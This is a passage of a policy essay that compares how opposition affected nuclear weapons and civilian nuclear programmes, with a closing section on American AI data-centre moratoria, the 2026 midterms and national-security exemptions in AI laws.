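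The parties settled in January 2025. The NNSA agreed to write an environmental impact statement for the whole program within two and a half years and to hold hearings in five places. Until it publishes a final decision, it may not bring nuclear material into the Savannah River plant, install classified equipment in the main building, or start building two facilities for inspecting and analyzing waste. Other construction may continue.

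Opponents of the plant disagreed about what they had won. *NNSA Assessing Environmental Impact of Pit Production* (Shetty, 2025) reported the plaintiffs' announcement that the agency had to halt all preparations for production at Savannah River. The Los Alamos Study Group, a rival organization in New Mexico, maintained in *Lawsuit attempting to halt South Carolina plutonium "pit" factory fails* (2025) that "nothing changes" at either site. The terms fit the study group's view better, though not completely. The four restrictions are real, but most apply to late steps in building a plant that is not due to operate until the 2030s.

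The draft study appeared in April 2026 and adds together the waste from both sites, which the earlier reviews had not done to the judge's satisfaction. The two plants would produce 739 to 1,399 cubic meters a year of transuranic waste, which is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. But even under the study's "no-action" option, Los Alamos would make at least 30 pits a year and construction at Savannah River would continue.

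*NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026) reports that at the hearings in May, Clements objected that the study still had no realistic plan for the waste, and Spaulding called it "a retroactive rubber stamp". Some local business groups spoke in favor of the plants. The NNSA argued that it had few alternatives to consider because Congress had instructed it the year before to pursue both sites. Congress can thus rule out most of the alternatives that a court could order an agency to study.

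The Energy Department began production before the study was finished. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, testified in the spring that Los Alamos had "just begun" making pits, and Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* reported a goal of 100 pits during Trump's term. On October 15, 2026, the department approved full construction of Savannah River's main building, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The final environmental decision is due in early 2027.

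Cost may threaten the plant more than the lawsuit does. Liang reports a provisional estimate of $25 billion to build it. In April, John Kennedy, the Republican senator who chairs the subcommittee that funds the plant, asked whether the country needs two pit factories. The department has also shifted $149 million from Savannah River to Los Alamos.

### Was it local harm, or military doubt?

Sentinel, the MX shelters, Rocky Flats and Semipalatinsk suggest that opponents succeed when the harm is local and visible. Fallout fits this pattern loosely, since it spread everywhere but the tooth survey let parents see it as a danger to their own children. The American moratorium does not fit, because by 1992 the tests were deep underground in a desert and few voters could have pointed to any effect on their lives. The Swedish and New Zealand campaigns do not fit either, since Sweden's weapon did not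 yet exist and the ships New Zealanders opposed might not have been carrying nuclear weapons.

Local harm was not enough, either. Utah ranchers lost thousands of sheep in 1953 after fallout drifted over their flocks. They sued the government and lost, and open-air testing in Nevada continued for years. The women at Greenham Common and the boaters at Bangor also lived beside the weapons they opposed. In most of this section's cases, opponents got something, so we can't tell from them how often local campaigns succeed.

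Local harm seems to affect the kind of concession a government makes. A government can satisfy people who object to a missile site in their town by putting it somewhere else, as Nixon did. Those who object to the missile itself gain nothing from the move, and they lose their most motivated allies. The 1963 treaty had the same effect on a larger scale.

Opponents usually ended a mission only where governments already doubted its military worth. Sweden's commanders had lost confidence in a small arsenal, Congress thought the Safeguard missile defense system was useless against a large attack, and the United States had more plutonium than it needed under Energy Secretary John Herrington. But governments were often divided. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush and the weapons laboratories wanted to continue nuclear testing, but Congress overruled them. The Soviet military wanted to keep using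 the Semipalatinsk test site but lost it because the Soviet state was losing control of Kazakhstan.

Wittner also describes a dispute in 1989, when the American and British governments wanted new short-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe. West European governments resisted because they feared another wave of protest. James Baker, the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that "we were losing the battle for public opinion". NATO put off the decision that May, months before the Berlin Wall fell. Public opinion delayed the missile, but Bush canceled it only a year later, when the armies it was meant to stop were already breaking up.

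Opponents also helped create some of the military doubt, so treating that doubt as a separate condition gives them too little credit. Senators who voted against Safeguard were repeating arguments that dissenting physicists had made in public, and Swedish protest began before the commanders changed their minds.

Whether a stoppage lasts seems to depend most on whether the government doubts that it needs the work. When investigators raided Rocky Flats in 1989, the government still wanted the plant's plutonium pits and planned to reopen it. The plant stayed shut because the government stopped needing those pits in 1992. Now that the government wants pits again, it is making them at Los Alamos and building a second factory. The groups that defeated it in court have so far won a study, five hearings and four restrictions.

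## Was it strategic value that protected the weapons?

Governments mostly gave up weapons work when they already doubted that they needed it. This suggests that warheads outlasted reactors because of their strategic value, meaning how useful a government thinks a technology is for deterring, fighting or outcompeting rival states. One testable implication is that if two nuclear activities face equal public opposition, the one that the government thinks national security depends on should be more likely to survive.

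A useful test of whether strategic value protected the weapons would compare activities that share a technology but serve different purposes. Warheads and power stations differ in ownership, funding, secrecy and location as well as purpose, so comparing them can't settle the question. The test also needs evidence of a program's strategic value that is independent of the government's decision to keep it. Otherwise every surviving program would count as strategically valuable, and the claim could never be proved wrong.

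### Reactors at sea

The US Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, got under way in January 1955. In 1959 the United States launched the *Savannah*, the world's first nuclear-powered merchant ship. The AEC and the U.S. Maritime Administration built it for Atoms for Peace, according to the Maritime Administration's *N.S. Savannah Decommissioning*. The government retired the ship in 1970 and removed its fuel the next year.

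The *Savannah* ran well, and more than a million people toured it, but it cost the government about $2 million a year more to run than an oil-fired ship of similar size. Shipping lines compete on price, and oil was cheap in 1970. The Navy paid for reactors because they let submarines stay underwater for months, which no oil-burning engine could do. A reactor needs no air, while a diesel submarine has to come near the surface for air to recharge its batteries.

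Protest had little to do with the *Savannah*'s retirement, so Japan offers a better test of whether strategic value protects nuclear ships from opposition. The Japanese *Mutsu* was one of only four nuclear-powered cargo ships ever built, according to the shipping trade publication MarineLink. In 1974 its reactor leaked radiation on the first trial, and angry fishermen kept it out of its home port for about six weeks. Japan spent years finding the ship another port, ran it on nuclear power only briefly in the early 1990s, and then removed the reactor. American nuclear submarines and carriers visited Japanese ports throughout those years despite repeated protests, and since 2008 the US Navy has based a nuclear-powered carrier at Yokosuka, near Tokyo. The Japanese government considered the American alliance vital and the *Mutsu* an experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the *Mutsu*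 had visibly malfunctioned and a treaty guaranteed the American ships' bases.

Military purpose did not protect every naval reactor. The U.S. Navy built nine nuclear-powered cruisers and retired them all in the 1990s, several of them well before the end of their expected lives, because it didn't want to pay to refuel and overhaul them. Gas turbines could drive a cruiser well enough. Russia still runs a fleet of civilian nuclear icebreakers, which can work in Arctic ice for months without refueling. The lack of a good substitute seems to matter at least as much as military purpose.

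Every American submarine and all 11 large carriers now run on reactors. Kristensen and Korda report plans for at least 12 Columbia-class submarines, the first of which was 60 percent complete in October 2025. The merchant ship *Savannah* is now a National Historic Landmark, and its owners are still working to terminate its reactor license. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) expected to finish in early 2026, but in March 2026 the NRC was still asking about the first of five final radiation reports (Hood 2026, *NS Savannah Request for Additional Information*).

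### Explosions for canals and gas

Nuclear explosives are a closer match. In 1957 the AEC set up Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for them, such as digging canals and harbors and releasing natural gas from rock. Edward Teller, the physicist who later urged Reagan to pursue missile defense, promoted the project in Alaska with the line "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card."

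The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests, with 35 explosions in all, between December 1961 and May 1973. The Livermore weapons laboratory led the work, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) carried it out, and 23 of the tests took place at the Nevada Test Site. The devices were so similar to warheads that the AEC at first ran the whole program in secret. The program's purpose was therefore one of the few things that clearly distinguished it from weapons testing.

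The AEC planned both peaceful and military nuclear explosions in Alaska. Under Project Chariot, it intended to blast a harbor at Cape Thompson, about 30 miles from the Inupiat village of Point Hope. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) describes how villagers who knew about the fallout from Bikini formed a council and wrote letters of protest. After biologists at the University of Alaska complained that the AEC had planned no ecological study, it commissioned one, which traced radioactivity from lichen to caribou to the people who ate the caribou. The AEC never built the harbor. In 1971, despite wider protest, it tested a warhead for the Safeguard antimissile system on Alaska's Amchitka Island. The more unpopular project went ahead, as the strategic-value claim predicts. But Chariot would have thrown fallout over hunting grounds, while the Amchitka device lay more than a mile beneath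 an island with no permanent residents.

The test ban treaty of 1963 also hurt Plowshare more than it hurt weapons testing. It prohibited any underground explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border. Weapons designers could bury their devices deeper, but digging a canal required explosions that broke the surface. Congress authorized $17.5 million to study a new canal across Central America. The study suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes during nuclear excavation, and its final report in 1970 advised against relying on the method. Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs that underground weapons tests would continue, but Plowshare had no such guarantee.

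Gas production was the program's best hope. Between 1967 and 1973, the government and private companies carried out three tests in New Mexico and Colorado. According to Pell, the companies paid 90 percent of the $6.5 million contract cost of the Rulison test and 85 percent of the $8.9 million cost of the Rio Blanco test. The wells produced gas, but it contained tritium and other radioactive material, and regulators would not let the companies sell it. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) puts total spending on gas tests at about $82 million by 1974. Even 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 percent of that. Weapons tests did not face this problem because they produced only information, which contamination does not spoil.

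Companies also gave way to protest sooner than the government did. Columbia Gas wanted to explode a 24-kiloton device under a Pennsylvania state forest to make a storage cavern. Opponents collected 4,600 signatures and, in April 1968, questioned the project's sponsors for more than three and a half hours at a public forum. The company withdrew within three months. Opponents of Rulison sued and lost when a federal judge ruled in March 1970 that burning off the gas posed no threat to public health. Judges deferred to the AEC over civilian explosions too, so judicial deference can't explain why only the weapons tests continued.

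The Energy Department dates Plowshare's end to June 30, 1975, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* and Pell both give 1977. Plowshare's last explosion was in May 1973. The United States carried out about 300 more weapons tests before its 1992 moratorium. Livermore attributes Plowshare's end to environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear technology, while the Energy Department gives more weight to cost and the growing availability of hydraulic fracturing. Poor economics would probably have ended the gas program without any protest, but protest made Congress less likely to keep funding it.

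The Soviet Union complicates this comparison. It set off about 120 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including some to put out fires at gas wells. The program had little strategic value, but it lasted 15 years longer than its American equivalent because it had no private partners who needed to make a profit and, for most of that time, no public that could object.

### Leaving reactors, keeping bombs

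Italy, Belgium and Germany decided to give up nuclear power while they hosted American B61 bombs, which their own pilots would drop in a war if the US president authorized it. In each country, the same voters and parties had to deal with both nuclear power and the bombs.

| Country | Decision to leave nuclear power | Reactors in November 2026 | Aircraft assigned to the American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
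| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | None; a new law allows rules for future ones | Tornado, with F-35A to replace it |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Two running, five shut; phase-out dropped in 2025 | F-16, with F-35A to replace it |
| Germany | Law of 2002, speeded up in 2011 | None since April 2023 | Tornado, with F-35A to replace it |

Germany is the most striking case. In October 2009 a new coalition under Angela Merkel promised to let reactors run longer and to seek the removal of the American bombs. Parliament backed removal by a large majority in March 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the same coalition ordered the reactors to close by 2022, but the bombs stayed. The government found it easier to abandon a major industry than to remove a few bombs.

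In January 2020 the Belgian parliament voted only 74 to 66 against a resolution to remove the bombs. Since then the hosts have strengthened the arrangement. Kristensen and Korda report that the United States has replaced the older bombs in Europe with the B61-12, whose guided tail makes it more accurate. Britain plans to buy 12 F-35As and become the sixth host.

The bombs had advantages apart from their military value. They belong to the United States, cost the host countries little, and sit at a handful of air bases, where governments officially neither confirm nor deny their presence. A host that sends them home risks a quarrel with its allies, and in 2012 NATO made any reduction conditional on reciprocal steps by Russia. Some military experts doubt that aircraft carrying the bombs could get through Russian air defenses. For the hosts, the bombs' strategic value lies largely in what they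 signal about the alliance.

Meanwhile, two of the three countries have reversed their policies on reactors. Belgium's parliament abandoned the phase-out in May 2025, according to *Belgien stoppt Rückbau aller Atomkraftanlagen* (2026) in Junge Freiheit, a right-wing German weekly. On April 30, 2026, the government and Engie, the French company that owns the plants, agreed to negotiate a state takeover of all seven reactors and halted dismantling. In The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*, Prime Minister Bart De Wever gives the aim as "less dependence on fossil fuel imports". By late October, De Wever had draft laws ready to force a sale, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). In November, the two sides extended the target date for the talks to December 12, according to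 World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

Italy has gone less far. On September 23, 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a nuclear power law by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026). The law gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites but authorizes no reactor (Los Angeles Times, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its first four reactors.

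Both governments now defend reactors on security grounds. Mediafax's *FT*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, links the European revival to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the war in Iran. The reversals fit the claim, since policy changed when governments began to see reactors as protection against hostile suppliers. But opposition had also weakened. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant. If strategic value includes affordable electricity as well as defense, almost any useful power station has it, so it can't be used to distinguish reactors from warheads.

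### Reactors in countries without bombs

Most countries with power reactors have never had nuclear weapons. Sweden, which had abandoned its bomb program, closed six of its 12 reactors after the 1980 referendum but still runs the other six. Mediafax lists Sweden and the Czech Republic among the countries that want larger reactor fleets. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and kept its two power reactors. Israel and North Korea have bombs but no nuclear power stations.

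Some of these governments may like having a head start toward a bomb, but that is hard to believe of Finland or Switzerland. A simpler explanation is that a finished reactor is cheap to run and hard to replace. Reactors clearly don't need military value to survive, though it may help in countries that have bombs.

### Do submarines keep British reactors alive?

Andy Stirling and Philip Johnstone, energy policy researchers at the University of Sussex, argue that it does. People had long known that civilian and military programs share materials, such as uranium and plutonium. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Hidden military implications of 'building back' with new nuclear in the UK* sets out the newer part of their argument, which concerns people and companies. Britain's small fleet of nuclear submarines depends on engineers, researchers and suppliers who know how to work with reactors.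 Civilian power stations keep more of them in work than the Navy could alone, and electricity customers pay for it.

Cox, Johnstone and Stirling (2023), in a report dating from 2016, noted that Britain planned up to 16 gigawatts of new nuclear power, about five times the output of Hinkley Point C, the station now under construction in Somerset. They found this plan hard to explain by official reasons alone, given the alternatives. According to a University of Oxford summary of a talk on their work, civilian contracts, mostly for smaller suppliers, largely fund the skills and supply chains behind the submarines.

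The documents they cite show that people in the submarine business wanted this help. *Military interests are pushing new nuclear power* reports that an executive at BAE Systems, which builds the submarines, suggested in 2007 that civilian programs could "mask" some of the military costs. A secret Ministry of Defence report of 2014 described how a decline in civilian nuclear power erodes military skills. *Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures* (Lowry 2018) reproduces testimony to Parliament from an official who had been responsible for negotiating the Hinkley contracts. He linked submarines and new warheads to a chance for the country to build up its nuclear skills, which he said would take concerted government action.

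None of this proves that ministers approved reactors to support submarines. Companies and unions that want public money have an incentive to mention defense, and ministers also had old power stations to replace and climate targets to meet. In *Are UK attachments to nuclear power at least partly a military romance?* (2018), Stirling and Johnstone call military interests "a major factor" in British policy, but not the only one. The University of Sussex's *Shining a light on the UK's nuclear deterrent* reports that the idea first met "significant scepticism" and has since gained acceptance "by some", though the university is not a neutral judge of its own researchers.

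Stirling and Johnstone are talking mainly about smaller contractors, who can work on both civilian and submarine reactors. That is a fair reply to critics who point out that a French state-owned company is building Hinkley to a French reactor design, while Rolls-Royce makes the submarine reactors. The American record is harder for them to explain, because the Navy kept building nuclear submarines with its own dedicated suppliers during the three decades when American utilities ordered no reactors. Australia bans nuclear power and still plans to buy nuclear submarines, relying on American and British industry. Any dependence of submarine programs on civilian reactors is probably strongest in countries like Britain and France, which build their own submarines but only a few at a time. In 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said that France could not have either civilian or military nuclear technology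 without the other.

Their estimate of the hidden subsidy, on the order of £1,000 or more per household, also needs care. For Britain's roughly 28 million households, that would total about £28 billion, close to the £31 billion the government budgeted for four new missile submarines. Some of the extra spending surely bought electricity or supported jobs that had nothing to do with the Navy.

*A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures* (Stirling and Johnstone, 2018) extends the argument to other countries. The pattern of closures is weak evidence that weapons help reactors survive. About 36 countries and territories have run power reactors, and five have closed them all: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan. None of the seven nuclear-armed states with power reactors has done so, but if the five had been picked at random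 from the 36, they would have included no nuclear-armed state about 32 percent of the time.

If Stirling and Johnstone are even partly right about Britain, some of its reactors survived because of their strategic value. British civilian nuclear power would then be a poor example of how a purely civilian program fares against opposition.

### Weighing the other explanations

Each comparison leaves room for other explanations.

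| Explanation | Navy ships and cargo ships | Weapons tests and Plowshare | Hosted bombs and European reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and demand | The *Savannah* cost more than oil-fired rivals | Gas sales could not repay the tests | Bombs cost hosts little; reactors need expensive upkeep |
| Substitutes | Oil could power cargo ships but not months underwater | Hydraulic fracturing could release gas | Other fuels and imports could replace reactors |
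| Who paid | Public money for both | Public money for weapons; companies paid most of the cost of two gas tests | Allies share the bombs' cost; Engie wanted to leave nuclear power |
| Secrecy | The *Savannah* welcomed visitors | Plowshare published most of its results | Hosts do not confirm the bombs are there |
| Distance | The *Mutsu* alarmed local fishermen | Gas tests had to go where the gas was | A few air bases, against large power stations |
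| Reciprocity | Little effect | Weapons tests stopped after a Soviet pause | NATO wanted Russian cuts; reactors could close without them |

Cost and the availability of substitutes explain much of the civilian retreat. The *Savannah* and the Plowshare gas wells were uneconomic even before opponents made things harder for them. Cost and substitutes also explain why the Navy retired its nuclear cruisers, which should have survived if strategic value alone were enough.

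State funding helped but was not enough. The Soviet civilian explosions and the French reactors lasted under state ownership, but Italy's reactors also belonged to a state company, and voters shut them anyway. Purpose can also influence ownership. In Belgium, Engie wanted to leave nuclear power and, according to Mediafax, extended two reactors only reluctantly, so the government, which had come to value them, offered to buy them.

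Secrecy and distance made protest harder, but neither reliably protected a program. Germans who followed politics knew roughly where the bombs were. The Amchitka test was so well known that protesters sailed toward it from Canada. Distance probably did more to protect the Nevada tests after they went underground, since few people lived close enough to worry about them.

The clearest difference between weapons and reactors is that cutting weapons can depend on a rival doing the same. Germany could close its reactors without asking Russia to close any. A president who gave up warheads alone would be accused of handing Moscow an advantage, which is partly why the freeze campaign asked both sides to halt. But the United States has sometimes acted without waiting for its rivals. Congress ordered the 1992 test moratorium while China was still testing, and President George H. W. Bush announced large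 cuts in short-range weapons in 1991 before the Soviet Union had agreed to match them.

Secrecy, public funding and reciprocity are partly results of strategic value. Governments classify warheads, pay for them with taxes and demand concessions before giving them up because they consider them important for defense. Subtracting the effects of these policies would therefore understate the role of strategic value. Still, governments can similarly protect projects they value for other reasons, as France did with its reactors.

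Strategic value probably explains most of the arsenal's survival but only a small part of the decline of American reactors. It is the best explanation for why Congress and successive presidents kept paying for nuclear weapons through decades of protest, and why Germany kept bombs that its own parliament wanted gone. It doesn't explain how many weapons a country keeps or which ones, since the American stockpile shrank and whole classes of weapon disappeared. Utilities stopped ordering reactors because costs rose and demand slowed, which would have happened whether or not the country had a bomb. At most, the lack of a military need gave Washington less reason to rescue the industry.

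## Does opposition to AI now limit civilian uses and spare military ones?

By early December 2026, opponents of AI had blocked or delayed many data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, but had done much less to limit what those companies sell. This only loosely fits the nuclear precedent. If strategic value protected warheads but not power stations, a backlash against AI might be expected to restrict commercial products and leave military ones alone. Laws on AI products often contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, defense or intelligence activity, but most of these laws impose few requirements on civilian companies either. The limits on data centers are stricter, and they usually depend on a building's size or power use rather than on who its customers are.

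### What people oppose

In October 2026, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults for ABC News and the Washington Post. Fifty-seven percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. They split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Nearly three-quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Two-thirds, including 54 percent of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

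The question probably influenced the 57 percent figure, since nearly everyone chose either good or bad. Many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, as about a third of respondents did in the spring survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). In the center's summer survey, only 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative.

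Opposition to data centers is stronger and has grown faster. In the Ipsos poll, 66 percent opposed new ones anywhere in the country and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that local opposition rose 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, while views of AI in general did not change. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) describes a similar change in Pew's surveys, where the share who thought data centers harmed nearby quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and the summer.

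In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin quote Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that data centers stand for a wider fear of losing jobs to AI. He may be right about some voters, but the Annenberg results suggest that the rise in 2026 had more to do with the buildings and the electricity, water and noise people associate with them.

Public opposition to AI extends to military uses. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36 percent supported it (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). More respondents, 65 percent, opposed a data center in their community.

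### Permits and ballots

A data center can be blocked at many of the same points as a nuclear reactor. Its developer needs land-use approval, environmental permits, a grid connection and, often, loans. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that towns or counties in at least fourteen states had moratoria on new data centers in December 2025. By November 2026, a tracker cited in Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* listed 372 moratoria and 43 permanent bans. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) cites another count of more than 500. The trackers evidently use different definitions of a moratorium, but local restrictions have spread.

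New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in July 2026. For a year, or until the state finishes new standards, its environmental department will not issue discretionary permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already judged the application complete. Fifty megawatts would supply about 37,500 homes at the conversion rate in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The governor also ordered a general environmental impact statement, much as the Calvert Cliffs decision forced the AEC to study every reactor.

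Other states did less than their announcements suggested. Maine's legislature passed a freeze in April, but the governor vetoed it. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a pause in permits late in his re-election campaign. Nazzaro and Frazin report that officials shut down an automatic approval system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

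On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A town can refuse a data center a building permit, whereas voters who backed the nuclear freeze in 1982 could only ask Washington to negotiate.

Many of the 2026 measures were modest. A common type caps a facility's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, and some limits last only 180 days. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that others were advisory. Among the strictest was a Kansas measure that imposed a ten-year ban on data centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

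State law often protects projects that already have approvals. According to National Law Review, those projects are likely to become more valuable because new limits will keep competitors out. The restrictions could therefore enrich the companies that built first.

It is too early to measure the effect on construction. Data center capacity under construction rose 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026), but that was before New York's halt and the November votes. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could delay as much as 45 percent of planned American data centers.

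Delay may hurt an AI company less than it hurt LILCO, which was tied to Long Island and to one plant. An AI company that cannot build in New York can try another state or country, and a chatbot's users don't have to live near its computers. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced a $15 billion data center program in Malaysia the day after the election. It must have planned the program well before the votes, but the announcement shows that large companies have alternatives.

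### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Those five states hold 37 percent of planned data center capacity, according to The National. The winners in the three largest promised some kind of pause, and Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026) describes their positions. Gina Hinojosa of Texas campaigned on a moratorium, stricter rules on water and power, and an end to tax breaks. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia wants a pause while the state studies the effects. Amy Acton of Ohio would let projects proceed if they pay all their utility costs, employ union labor and use old industrial land.

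Support for stronger regulation of data centers is now common in both parties. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races that the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoria, according to the AP's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. These are still promises, since the new governors take office in January 2027.

AI helped the Democrats but did not decide the election. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Associated Press found that about a quarter of voters called data centers crucial, well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living. Gasoline prices were the highest ever on an Election Day. Voters who blamed data centers for their electricity bills may have been motivated by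 the bills themselves.

The industry also learned that its money had limited influence on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), had $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival, Public First Action, which favors more regulation, raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future's network spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation, and he lost his primary. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays The Intercept's finding that the two networks then mostly withdrew, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most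 of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races lost.

### Rules on products and workplaces

States passed 131 AI laws in 2025, out of 1,134 bills introduced, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count is weak evidence of how many of those laws changed what companies did.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on companies |
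|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | At least one app blocked users in the state |
| EU ban on reading emotions at work | In force since February 2025 | Employers may not use such tools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| New York City audits of hiring software | Enforced since July 2023 | Few employers published an audit |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
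| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Replaced in May 2026 | None, because it never took effect |
| New York State's data center halt | In force since July 2026 | No new discretionary permits for the largest projects |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Pending | None |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary promises |

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that an enacted rule can be largely symbolic. It requires employers that use these tools to publish an annual audit for racial and sex bias. After enforcement began, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so the researchers could not tell whether the rest were breaking it.

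Colorado's act would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with one based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a broad AI law in 2026 after the industry asked the governor to veto it.

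Lawsuits and regulators have sometimes changed AI products faster than legislatures have. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025 after bereaved parents sued it, but it kept selling its product. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy controls and an age check.

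### What the exemptions cover

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest civilian law on AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only military purposes. National governments added defense and national security during the negotiations.

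The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use technology. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, might help a student with an essay and an intelligence officer with a report on the same day. The act's introductory notes explain what happens in such cases:

- If a company builds a targeting system only for an army, the act does not apply.
- If it sells one system to both the public and a defense ministry, the company must comply, but the ministry's own military use stays exempt.
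- If a police force later takes over a system built for the army, the act applies to the police work.

The exemption therefore depends on how the technology is used. An army that buys a commercial model may benefit from safety testing the company did for civilian customers, but the act places no duty on the army.

Defenders of the exemption point out that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and that the law of war is better suited to weapons. Civil liberties groups objected that a government could use tools the act otherwise bans by calling its surveillance a matter of national security. Article 2(3) may not prove that strategic value protects military AI, because the EU had little power over armies to begin with. But governments widened the clause, which they would not have needed to do if they had been content with the treaties.

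The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a separate AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defense completely. Governments also need not apply it to national security activities, though they should still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency therefore remains bound by its government's existing general obligations, but the convention doesn't subject it to any specific to AI.

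American state laws barely apply to federal defense work. Colorado's 2024 act exempted work under contracts with the Defense Department, unless the AI helped make decisions about jobs or housing. California's law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those that sell to the Pentagon. But it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and companies may remove details from their published plans to protect national security. Nor does it regulate how the Pentagon uses a model, which states have no more power to control than they have to control warheads.

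New York's data center halt, by contrast, depends on how many megawatts a building uses, so serving military customers doesn't exempt a commercial data center. The government could avoid such rules by building on federal land, but much of the AI the Pentagon uses comes from companies that also serve the public.

### The China argument

President Trump opposes limits on the commercial industry too, and justifies this largely by competition with China. On November 20, 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning "super intelligence". He warned that a backlash against data centers could let China catch up, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. When the Washington Post asked about its poll, a White House spokeswoman replied that Trump would keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers, the Czech news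 site iDNES.cz reported.

By the 1970s, federal officials were promoting reactors as a substitute for foreign oil, but they seldom argued that the country needed utilities' reactors to keep up with the Soviet Union. A similar argument about rivals is more plausible for AI because the same model can serve civilian and military customers. Birnbaum notes reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. If companies cannot build enough data centers, military users of their models might also have to wait.

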